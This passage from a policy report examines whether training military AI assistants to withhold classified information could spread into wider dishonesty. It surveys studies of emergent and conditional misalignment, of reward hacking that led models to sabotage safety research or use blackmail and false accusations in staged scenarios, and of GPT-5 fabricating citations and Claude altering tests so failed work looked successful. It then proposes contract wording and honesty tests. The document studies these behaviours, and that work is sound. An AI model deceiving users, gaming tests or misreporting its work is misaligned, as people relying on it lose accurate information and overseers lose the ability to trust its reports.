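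According to the paper, the usual alignment methods train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and secrecy conflicts with this. That is only partly right, because a model that openly refuses to answer is still being honest. Secrecy conflicts with honesty when the model deceives users or misleads them by omission.

CNAS concludes from this that models are harder to align when the right behaviour depends on who has authorised what. The experiments on access rules support this conclusion, because models trained in graduated disclosure still leaked secrets and frontier models often failed authorised users.

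The last part of the argument is conjecture. CNAS wants models that can keep secrets and deceive when authorised, without those behaviours "bleeding into unauthorized ones or becoming dangerously internalized". It cites no experiment in which secrecy training had either effect, and its only reference here is to the written specifications that AI companies now train models to follow. It suggests that models may be more likely to misbehave in military settings, because war produces situations unlike the training data and because many stories feature military AI that turns on its operators. But it acknowledges that there is "only limited research" on this.

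### Narrow training with broad effects

The main reason to take the conjecture seriously is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the resulting models praised Nazis, lied when asked factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice, although they were fine-tuned only on code.

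Insecure code resembles a silent omission in that the user receives work that looks complete, with no hint of the flaw. Unlike the omission, hiding the flaw protects nobody and follows no rule.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. The model's score on MASK, an honesty test that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

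*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports much smaller effects in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. On DeceptionBench, where a higher score means more deception, the model scored 21.1% before any extra training. Training on severely insecure code raised the score to 27.8%, but training on severely wrong mathematics lowered it to 20.0%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 180 cases, so the increase would be only 12 cases.

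Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rival explanations are based on different models and data, so nobody can test them against each other. The kind of misbehaviour also depends on the data: models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tend to give harmful recommendations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage varies between test questions, so a model could do well on a handful of honesty questions and badly on the rest.

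One interpretation is that the model learns to play the character its training examples suggest. Someone who hides flaws from a customer is probably a saboteur, and a saboteur would do other bad things too. If this is right, secrecy training might do little harm as long as the examples suggest a discreet professional, such as a doctor who will not discuss one patient with another. Examples that suggest a person who misleads colleagues and gets away with it would be riskier. The graduated-disclosure answer that let an analyst think nobody was losing their job looks like the riskier kind.

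### Misbehaviour that depends on the setting

A clearance rule requires a model to behave conditionally, withholding from one user and answering another in full. Dubiński and colleagues studied what else a model learns when the harmful examples in its training data all share a feature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but it did so 4.3% of the time when asked how to make one in the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time in response to a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. It did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness.

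They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. But the rate was 25.0% when it was instructed to format its answer as Python code, and still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code. Some developers try to repair a model by training it on good conversations afterwards. After 10,000 of these, models could still look fine on the standard questions and misbehave when the prompt contained cues related to code.

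On a classified network, the equivalent cues would be security labels and the user's role, which accompany almost every question. An assistant that had learned to conceal things when these cues were present could pass a public honesty test and still be evasive in most of its real work. Nobody has shown that secrecy training has this effect, but an honesty test without labels and roles could not rule it out.

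### Whether permission stops the spread

If misbehaviour spreads because the model learns that it is doing something wrong, telling it that the behaviour is allowed might limit the spread. This matters for need-to-know rules because secrecy under orders is allowed.

The best evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy Anthropic tried was a training prompt that described cheating as acceptable. Models trained with this prompt still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

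Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave the model 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. They measured misbehaviour with an automated auditor and two staged scenarios. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in the other it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Over five training runs, the cheating models' combined misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.36. When the training prompt stated that cheating counted as "aligned behavior", the models also cheated, but they scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

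The remedy does not always work. Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that the permission can become a trigger. Their models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the permission, even if it meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when a model trained on its own outputs or on examples that included written reasoning. This is a bad sign for a clearance rule, because "this user is read into H" and "this user is not read into H" differ by only one word.

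Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then described cheating favourably and continued to do so when challenged. Yet once these models learned to cheat, they scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models not trained on the documents. An agency should therefore not treat a model's ability to explain and defend its secrecy policy as evidence of how later training will affect it.

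Their explanation is that the documents had to break an existing association between cheating and bad character. Documents that created a new association between cheating and particular ethical views did steer what the model learned. It is unclear which case secrecy resembles more, because human writing associates concealment with liars but also with lawyers, priests and good friends.

### Reasons that carried over

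Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Anthropic's models from resorting to blackmail, sabotage and false accusations in fictional dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but this reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the assistant's values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%.

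They then tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Three million tokens of these (tokens are the fragments of text a model processes) worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the direct examples. Training on the advice also improved results on a broader automated audit, whereas the direct examples suppressed misbehaviour mainly in situations like those in the training data. The quality of the advice mattered, since misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1% when the team skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

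In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In further tests, the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

This is the best evidence that an agency could teach a model the purpose of a secrecy rule along with the rule. But Kutasov and colleagues tested blackmail and sabotage, not secrecy, and worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. The same limit could apply to graduated disclosure, which can reward answers that mislead by omission.

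Applying the method to secrecy would take care, because the successful answers explained their reasons to the user. An assistant that told the planner why it was withholding the ambush report would reveal the report. Advice conversations avoid this problem. For example, a trainee security officer could ask what to do about a warning that a colleague needs but is not allowed to see. The assistant could explain why the source must stay secret and why the colleague still must not be left thinking the road is safe.

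Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a less encouraging assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training failed to generalise, and they showed success only with particular datasets on a limited set of tests.

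If a military assistant's training generalises poorly, its habit of withholding information might stay within the settings the agency trained it for. But the honesty that a company taught the model in ordinary conversations might not carry over to a classified network either.

### What censored models add

Some widely used models already withhold facts from the public because of how their developers trained them. Chinese open models often refuse, deflect or falsely answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two Qwen3 models that do this. When asked how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, one replied that the government had always protected those traditions. The models occasionally answered such questions correctly, so they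 had the knowledge.

The team started with 960 questions and kept those that drew the least accurate answers, including 90 for the final test, so the results do not show how often Qwen3 misleads people in normal use. Even so, suppressed facts proved hard to keep hidden. Fine-tuning on honest answers about unrelated subjects made the models more truthful about the censored ones. Putting 16 truthful answers to other questions before the prompt also helped, although no technique eliminated every falsehood. The models could also identify their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model.

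Censorship resembles a clearance rule in that both train a model to withhold facts it has. But censorship depends on the topic and applies to everyone, so the model never has to recognise a user who is entitled to the full answer. It also often replaces the fact with a falsehood, which need-to-know does not require. These results also don't show whether censorship made Qwen3 less honest about uncensored topics such as roads and bridges, which would require comparing it with the same model without the censorship training.

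If general honesty training brings out facts that a model has learned to suppress, an agency that trains secrets into a model and later trains it to be more honest may make the model more likely to reveal those secrets.

After honesty training, a model seems to keep secrets better if it receives them in its instructions. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes attempts to train deception out of a model, then tests of whether it could still keep legitimate secrets from the user, such as a surprise party, an embargoed announcement or a medical confidence. With one method, PACT, the model failed to keep 2 secrets in one round and 5 in another, while the original model failed on 2 in each. The numbers are small, but they are some evidence that a model can become less deceptive without losing much discretion. They are also another reason to keep secrets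 in documents that software can control rather than in the model's parameters.

### Harms to look for

If trained withholding did spread, the most direct harm would be false denials to people entitled to an answer. For example, an intelligence officer who is read into H might ask about route B, and the assistant might falsely reply that it has no threat reports. This is worse than a wrongful refusal, because the officer would stop looking instead of trying another source.

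The assistant might also hide its own errors. Suppose its search of the patrol logs fails halfway through and it answers from the half it has. If training has rewarded smooth, partial answers, it may not mention the failure. Models already do similar things without secrecy training. CNAS cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 knowingly made up citations and claimed to have done things it had not, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered tests so that a failed coding task looked successful. An agency therefore has to check whether secrecy training raises the existing rate of this behavior.

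Withholding from auditors would be harder to catch. After an ambush, an inspector might ask which reports the assistant had that morning. If the training examples included planners and intelligence officers but no inspectors, the model would have to infer what an inspector may see, and it might withhold reports the inspector is allowed to read. Its written reasoning may not reveal that it withheld them. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

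The assistant might also favour one office over another, for example by giving the intelligence staff fuller answers than logistics staff with the same access, because the intelligence staff usually had more access in its training data. This is the most speculative of the harms, but a reward like the one in graduated disclosure, which favours fuller answers for senior people, could lead to it. Neither office would be likely to notice, because each sees only its own answers.

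Someone who tampered with a model could cause any of these harms on purpose, and many of the same checks would help detect the tampering.

### An experiment that would settle it

No known public experiment has trained a model on clearance rules and then measured its honesty in other work, though several have come close. The graduated-disclosure study measured leaks and correctness only on records like those in the training data. The study that fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on rules about staff records also tested the model's general reasoning, an unrelated skill, but not its honesty.

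*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes models that learned to give hints about a secret word without ever revealing it, even to a user who guessed correctly. The research focused on extracting the word from them. The models are public, so anyone could compare their MASK scores with those of the original model. This would be an easy first step, although keeping a word secret in a game is very different from protecting compartmented information.

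A proper test would use invented records and train five versions of the same open model.

| Version | What training rewards | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full answers | Complete answers for every user | The effect of fine-tuning on these records, without any secrecy |
| Withholding with notice | Leaving out restricted facts, with a notice of withholding on every answer | Whether withholding spreads even when users know about it |
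| Silent omission | Leaving out the same facts without a notice | Whether hiding the gap makes the model less honest elsewhere |
| False denial | Telling users without access that the facts do not exist | Whether authorised lying leads to unauthorised lying |
| Silent omission with reasons | Silent omission, plus advice conversations about why the rule exists and where it stops | Whether reasons limit the spread |

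Researchers would then test all five versions on work that has nothing to do with access. They could run MASK, ask for a report on a task in which a tool had silently failed, and have an inspector with full access ask what the model left out. They should run each test with and without security labels and user roles, to catch misbehaviour that appears only in familiar settings. Results vary between training runs, so each version needs about five runs. The 25 runs would take about a month on one set of machines at the speed of the graduated-disclosure experiments.

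The tests would have to be large, because even a small increase in dishonesty matters when thousands of people rely on the answers. The usual formula for the number of answers needed from each version is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two rates of dishonest answers. The constant 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. To tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 4%, researchers would need about 1,140 answers from each version, over six times as many cases as DeceptionBench appears to have. Even this is a minimum, because the formula assumes that answers are independent, and answers from the same training run are not.

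If the silent-omission models hid failed searches more often than the full-answer models, but the models that gave a notice did not, the danger would lie in hiding that something was withheld. An agency could reduce that danger by training models to give a notice. If the models that gave a notice also became less honest, CNAS would be right to worry about withholding itself, and agencies would have a strong reason not to train models to withhold at all. If none of the versions differed from the full-answer models, that would be reassuring about models of that type and size, but an agency would still need to repeat the test on the model it planned to use.

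## Writing the requirement and the contract

An agency that wants its assistant to tell planners when their information has gaps has to write that requirement into the contract. American rules call for models that are truthful, secure and tested, but none of the main rules covers what a system must tell a user when it withholds something. A vendor could follow all of them and still deliver an assistant that lists the advantages of route B without mentioning the ambush.

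### What "truthful" means in the rules

The Department of War (2026) set its current policy in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January. The strategy bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with their ability to give "objectively truthful responses to user prompts". Hegseth gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity", to be used as a primary criterion for choosing models.

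The 90 days ended on 9 April. The department does not appear to have published any benchmarks, although it may have issued them internally. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes the institute's technology policy director, Mark Dalton, who called the deadline unrealistic. Dalton agreed that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets.

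Even a good benchmark might not help the convoy planner. The strategy targets one cause of untruthful answers, ideological tuning, but a security label can also lead an assistant to leave out the ambush report. Without the report, each statement in the answer could still be objectively true.

Other parts of the strategy will affect a buyer more. By 8 July the department was to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, so that vendors could not forbid uses that the law allows. New models must reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. No statute requires a notice of withholding,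 so the board could waive a requirement for one.

The "any lawful use" term may also weaken the honesty rules that vendors train into their models. The strategy calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Telling an approved cover story to a cleared colleague may be lawful, and an official who wanted an assistant to tell one could treat the vendor's rule against lying as one of these constraints. Users' protection would then depend on the government's own requirements.

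The White House has a fuller definition of truthfulness. In December 2025, its budget director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out an executive order on "woke" AI. Vought (2025) requires agencies to put two principles into new contracts for language models: ideological neutrality and "truth-seeking". The second means that a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

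That phrase comes close to requiring a notice that information has been withheld, because the planner's information is incomplete. But it more naturally describes information that nobody has than information that an access rule keeps from one user.

The memorandum does not bind the convoy assistant in any case. It exempts national security systems, which by law include those used for intelligence activities or for the command and control of forces, and only encourages agencies to follow it for such systems where practicable. The buyer of an unclassified planning tool would first have to determine whether the exemption applies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026), which contains instructions for the department's contracting officers on carrying out the memorandum, lists a federal guideline on identifying national security systems among its references.

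Defence buyers could still borrow much from M-26-04. It requires vendors to provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores, instructions for users, and a way to report bad answers. An agency can also ask what instructions the model has for responding when information is incomplete, what kinds of output its filters restrict, how it scores on honesty tests, and what a reseller has changed. The agency should make the important requirements material to payment, so it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

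Most of this information goes to the agency rather than to the person asking the question. The main exception is that developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vought's memorandum has no similar rule for facts a system leaves out. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

### What the 2026 defence act requires

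Congress sets much of defence policy through an annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025, and five of its sections bear on an assistant that keeps secrets.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) is the most promising provision for the convoy planner. It orders the department to form a team that will write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation and compliance with ethical principles. It could easily include a rule on notices of withholding, and a program office still has time to propose one because the framework is not due until June 2027.

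Once the framework exists, the department must use it to assess every "major" AI system. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet other conditions. A general assistant on a Secret enclave would probably qualify. An assistant built for one small special access program probably would not, even though secrecy is strictest there and users have the fewest colleagues who could correct a misleading answer.

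Two other sections deal with security. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy on threats such as data leakage, tampering with models and prompts designed to override a model's rules, along with standards for auditing and monitoring. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends security requirements to contractors, but requires the department to weigh them against how much they would slow AI down. Both sections address leaked secrets and systems corrupted by an enemy, so neither would cover an assistant that told the planner route B was safe.

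The last two sections apply to intelligence agencies. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) requires their chief information officer to draft template contract terms on data rights, competition and dependence on proprietary technology. Agency heads must consider these terms but need not adopt them. They must also track how their AI performs, including its transparency and trustworthiness. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* extends the agencies' AI policies, as far as possible, to publicly available models that run in classified environments. It also calls for risk-based testing standards and secure facilities where agencies can test a model before they buy it.

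This right to test first could be very useful, because a public demonstration cannot show how a model behaves around real security labels. But the common uses that Section 6603 gives as examples are machine translation and object detection and recognition, where the question of withholding information hardly arises. The section also states that it does not authorise intelligence officials to have a vendor favour a particular viewpoint, but it sets no such limit on having a vendor conceal a fact from the agency's own staff.

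| Section | What is due | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Team to assess AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Department-wide AI security policy | 16 June 2026 |
| 1513 | Update to Congress on security rules for contractors | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on the department's AI security | 31 August 2026 |
| 6602 | List of AI systems that intelligence agencies could share | 18 December 2026 |
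| 1533 | Lead organisations for each type of AI application | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assessment of all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The first four deadlines have passed. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department met them, because these sections require briefings and reports to congressional committees but do not require the department to publish them. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) suggested in April that Congress might want to oversee how the department carries out the act. A buyer inside the government can ask the Chief Digital and AI Office directly, and should also check the 2027 act, since each year's law can amend the previous one.

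The Pentagon's existing security guidance for AI does not fill the gap. The *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) leaves differences between classification levels to other policies and the performance of AI systems to a separate toolkit. It does recommend that security teams regularly examine a system's outputs and decide whether the system needs a higher security category. Such reviews might catch an assistant piecing together secrets from harmless documents.

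### Allied principles and outside audits

Britain's main directive is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which requires the people concerned to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. NATO's six principles, which allies agreed in 2021, also call for AI to be understandable and transparent.

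These principles give a buyer a better argument for a notice than the American rules on truthfulness do. A planner who mistakes a partial search for a complete one has not understood the output, even if every word of it is true. But the principles are vaguer than those rules, and they do not address systems that are not allowed to explain themselves fully.

Outside audits may eventually help. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House said on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An agency should ask to see any findings about a model it plans to buy. But an audit of a company's internal controls would not show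 what information a planner would get from a particular system set up with the agency's own library and access rules.

### The Anthropic dispute

An assistant may also withhold things because of its vendor's rules. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how far a vendor may limit the military's use of its model. Anthropic's terms let defence and intelligence agencies use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

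In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, and it refused on the second day. The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws.

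Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, that new data might degrade the model, and that the department would be running a "black box" with possible hidden biases or backdoors. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a similar case without accusing Anthropic of bad faith. The institute, which supported the government in court, argues that a vendor's ability to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if the vendor does not intend sabotage.

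Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. After it hands over a model, it cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it. The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

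On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims about one of the designations and related orders. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company lacked access to deployed models. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them.

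The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law behind this designation is broader. The majority read it to cover the risk that any person might manipulate a product to deny its function, and held that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges answered the argument that Anthropic had no remote "kill switch" by saying that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions indefinitely. Reuters quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

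Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The words "honest and upfront" matter to a buyer because Anthropic had stated its limits openly in its contracts, and a restriction that a vendor trained into a model without disclosing it would be far more dangerous.

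The litigation continues, and Lin's ruling remains in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

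Both sides have a point about the technology. Anthropic apparently could not switch off a model in use, but the department could not tell from a new model's parameters what it had learned to refuse. At the May hearing, one of the majority judges called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every vendor's models have this problem, so excluding one company does not solve it. An agency can reduce the risk by testing each new version, seeing the vendor's rules and keeping the right to run the old version until it accepts the new one.

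The majority's reasoning could weaken vendors who want their models to be honest with users, though neither court considered whether models should be. If the department ordered a model that would tell cover stories to the department's own planners, and a vendor refused, the department might argue that the vendor was denying it a lawful function. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. An agency would be unwise to rely on vendors to protect its users from deception.

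### What OpenAI and Google have agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the terms, which allow use "for all lawful purposes" but limit domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. The company says it keeps full discretion over its safety layer, which includes classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses). It runs this layer itself, supplies its models only through the cloud and keeps security-cleared engineers and safety researchers involved.

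By this account, OpenAI has more control over a running system than Anthropic had, because it can update its classifiers while people are using the model. Michael had feared that Anthropic might alter a system during an operation. The department seems to have cared more about whether a vendor accepted its "lawful purposes" term than about whether the vendor had the technical means to intervene.

OpenAI's arrangement also complicates need-to-know. Suppose an intelligence officer asks about route B and the assistant answers from the ambush report. A classifier that reads the answer is handling material from compartment H, so the classifier and its records need the same protection as the report. A cleared OpenAI engineer who investigates an alert would also need to be read into H. The published terms do not cover these cases.

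The terms exclude the department's own intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, unless they sign a new agreement. An assistant that served both army planners and one of these agencies could therefore fall under two contracts with different disclosure rules.

Much less is public about Google's terms. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists Google among the companies approved for classified networks in May, but gives no contract language for any of them. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies were still settling the details. Google has probably accepted "any lawful use", since the strategy required that term in every AI contract by July. It is unclear from the announcement whether Google runs its own safety layer on classified networks, or has to tell the department what its filters block.

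Users may find it hard to tell a vendor's filter from an access rule. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If the convoy planner asked how an armed group might attack a column of trucks, a filter meant for the public could also block the request. The planner might then wrongly conclude that secret reporting about an attack existed.

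### Sample requirements for the convoy assistant

The illustrative wording below does not come from any government document. It assumes that the assistant retrieves only documents the planner is allowed to read, and that a deconfliction officer can see both the convoy plans and the secret reporting.

| Requirement | Sample wording | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| No false denials | "The system shall never tell a user that no information exists. It shall state which records it searched, up to what date, and what it found in them." | Vendor |
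| Standing notice | "Every answer shall carry the same notice that the user's access may not cover all relevant reporting. The notice shall stay with the answer when a user copies, prints or exports it." | Vendor |
| Named person to ask | "The notice shall name the deconfliction officer on duty and give a number that someone answers at all hours." | Agency |
| Logged withholding | "Each compartment shall receive a copy of every question and record the user, the time, any restricted report that bears on the question, and the rule that kept it back." | Vendor and agency |
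| Access to disclosure rules | "The vendor shall give the government every instruction, filter and training rule that makes the system withhold, refuse or reword an answer, including the vendor's own. It shall not change any of them in service without written agreement." | Vendor |
| Labelled vendor refusals | "When the vendor's own safety rules cause a refusal, the system shall say so." | Vendor |

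The first requirement forbids true denials as well as false ones, because if true denials were allowed, the absence of one would reveal the ambush report. The agency also has a duty to keep cover stories out of the planner's library.

Logging omissions requires a separate process. Software that checks the planner's access before it searches never finds the ambush report, so it has no omission to record. Each compartment has to run the question against its own reports. In compartment H, the assistant that checks convoy plans could do this.

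A vendor's written rules may not match what its model learned from them, so the government should also receive the vendor's test results and the right to run its own tests. It should make these requirements material to payment, as M-26-04 recommends. Otherwise, a vendor could treat a missing notice as a minor defect.

Labelling the vendor's refusals would not expose secrets in this design. Access rules determine which documents the assistant can search and never cause a visible refusal, so the planner learns only that the vendor's filter blocked the question. In a system where access rules can also cause refusals, the label would help a spy identify the refusals caused by access rules, and the agency should drop this requirement.

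### Cost, delay and security

The largest recurring cost is probably staffing the telephone. Covering one post at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and realistically five or more once they take leave. The extra cost would be much smaller at the many headquarters that already have deconfliction officers. An agency without such a post should not put a telephone number in the notice until it can staff the line.

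With ten compartments, logging would also require eleven searches for every question instead of one. The agency could reduce the number of searches by logging only questions that mention a place, a time or a movement, although it would then miss some omissions. It could also start with the few compartments that hold most of the warnings about threats to its own forces.

Delay is a more serious objection in a department that wants new models within 30 days. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's article for program managers, discusses that demand alongside the binding requirements of the defence act. But most of the sample requirements do not depend on the model. Ordinary software can add the notice, the contact and the log, and these can stay in place when the agency changes models. The January strategy supports this by telling program managers to buy systems whose parts they can replace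 separately. After a change, the agency would need to recheck only how the model words its answers and what rules its vendor has added.

These checks will take less time if the government has standard tools for them. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon and intelligence agencies were looking for a system to test vendors' models under a project called MYSTIC DEPOT. If the Barrier Removal Board waives a requirement to save time, the agency should tell the people who use the assistant. Otherwise, planners who had learned to expect the notice might assume that the search was complete when no notice appeared.

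The security objections are strongest against the log. It matches questions with the secret reports that would have answered them, so it is almost an index of what the army knows, and a spy would want it as much as the reports. Each compartment should keep its own log under its own label, since a combined log would carry the label of every compartment it covers. The list of disclosure rules could reveal the names of secret programs, so it belongs in a classified annex that only people who are read in can open.

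Vendors may object that their filters are trade secrets and that describing them would help people evade them. The government already handles proprietary information, and the sample wording does not ask for a model's parameters, which M-26-04 also advises agencies not to demand where they can avoid it. A filter that works only while its rules are secret would offer little protection against an insider. The ban on changing rules while the system is in use is harder to defend, because a vendor may need to block a new attack within hours. A reasonable compromise would let the vendor make urgent changes immediately if it tells the agency the same day and can reverse them on request.

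An agency that cannot afford every measure should start with the ban on denials and the standing notice, which cost very little, and add the named officer as soon as it can staff the post.

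## Testing that the system withholds without deceiving

A contract that bans denials and requires a standing notice protects the planner only if the agency can check that the assistant complies. Security staff will naturally count leaks, but a leak test alone rewards an assistant that lies well. An assistant that tells every planner "There are no threats on route B" gets a perfect score because it never reveals the ambush report. An assistant that gives the notice and refers the planner to the deconfliction officer scores no better, although its answer might save the convoy.

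### Five measures

An agency can catch the lie by scoring the same answers in several ways. It still needs the leak rate, but testers should calculate this only from questions where there was something to hide, because thousands of harmless questions about bridge weights would make any system look safe. Testers should also check for hints, which they can do by asking each question twice, once with the ambush report in the library and once without it, and having a reader guess which answer is which. If the reader is right about half the time, the answers don't reveal whether the report was there. A reader who is nearly always wrong is also a bad sign, as with GPT-5.4's stories.

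The false-denial rate is the share of trials in which the system tells the user it has no relevant information, out of all trials in which it has some.

The notice rate is the share of answers that carry the notice of withholding. For a standing notice the target is 100%, and testers should check the rate separately for questions with and without a restricted report. Suppose a fault leaves the notice off 10% of ordinary answers but only 1% of answers about routes with a hidden warning. If 4% of routes have such a warning, a spy who sees no notice can lower the estimated chance of a warning on that route to about 0.4%.

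Wrongful withholding is the share of requests from authorised users in which the system refuses or leaves out something they are allowed to have. Frontier models failed 37% of the authorised requests in SudoBench, so systems that are otherwise good may do worst on this measure. Testers should record silent omissions separately from refusals because silent omissions are more dangerous.

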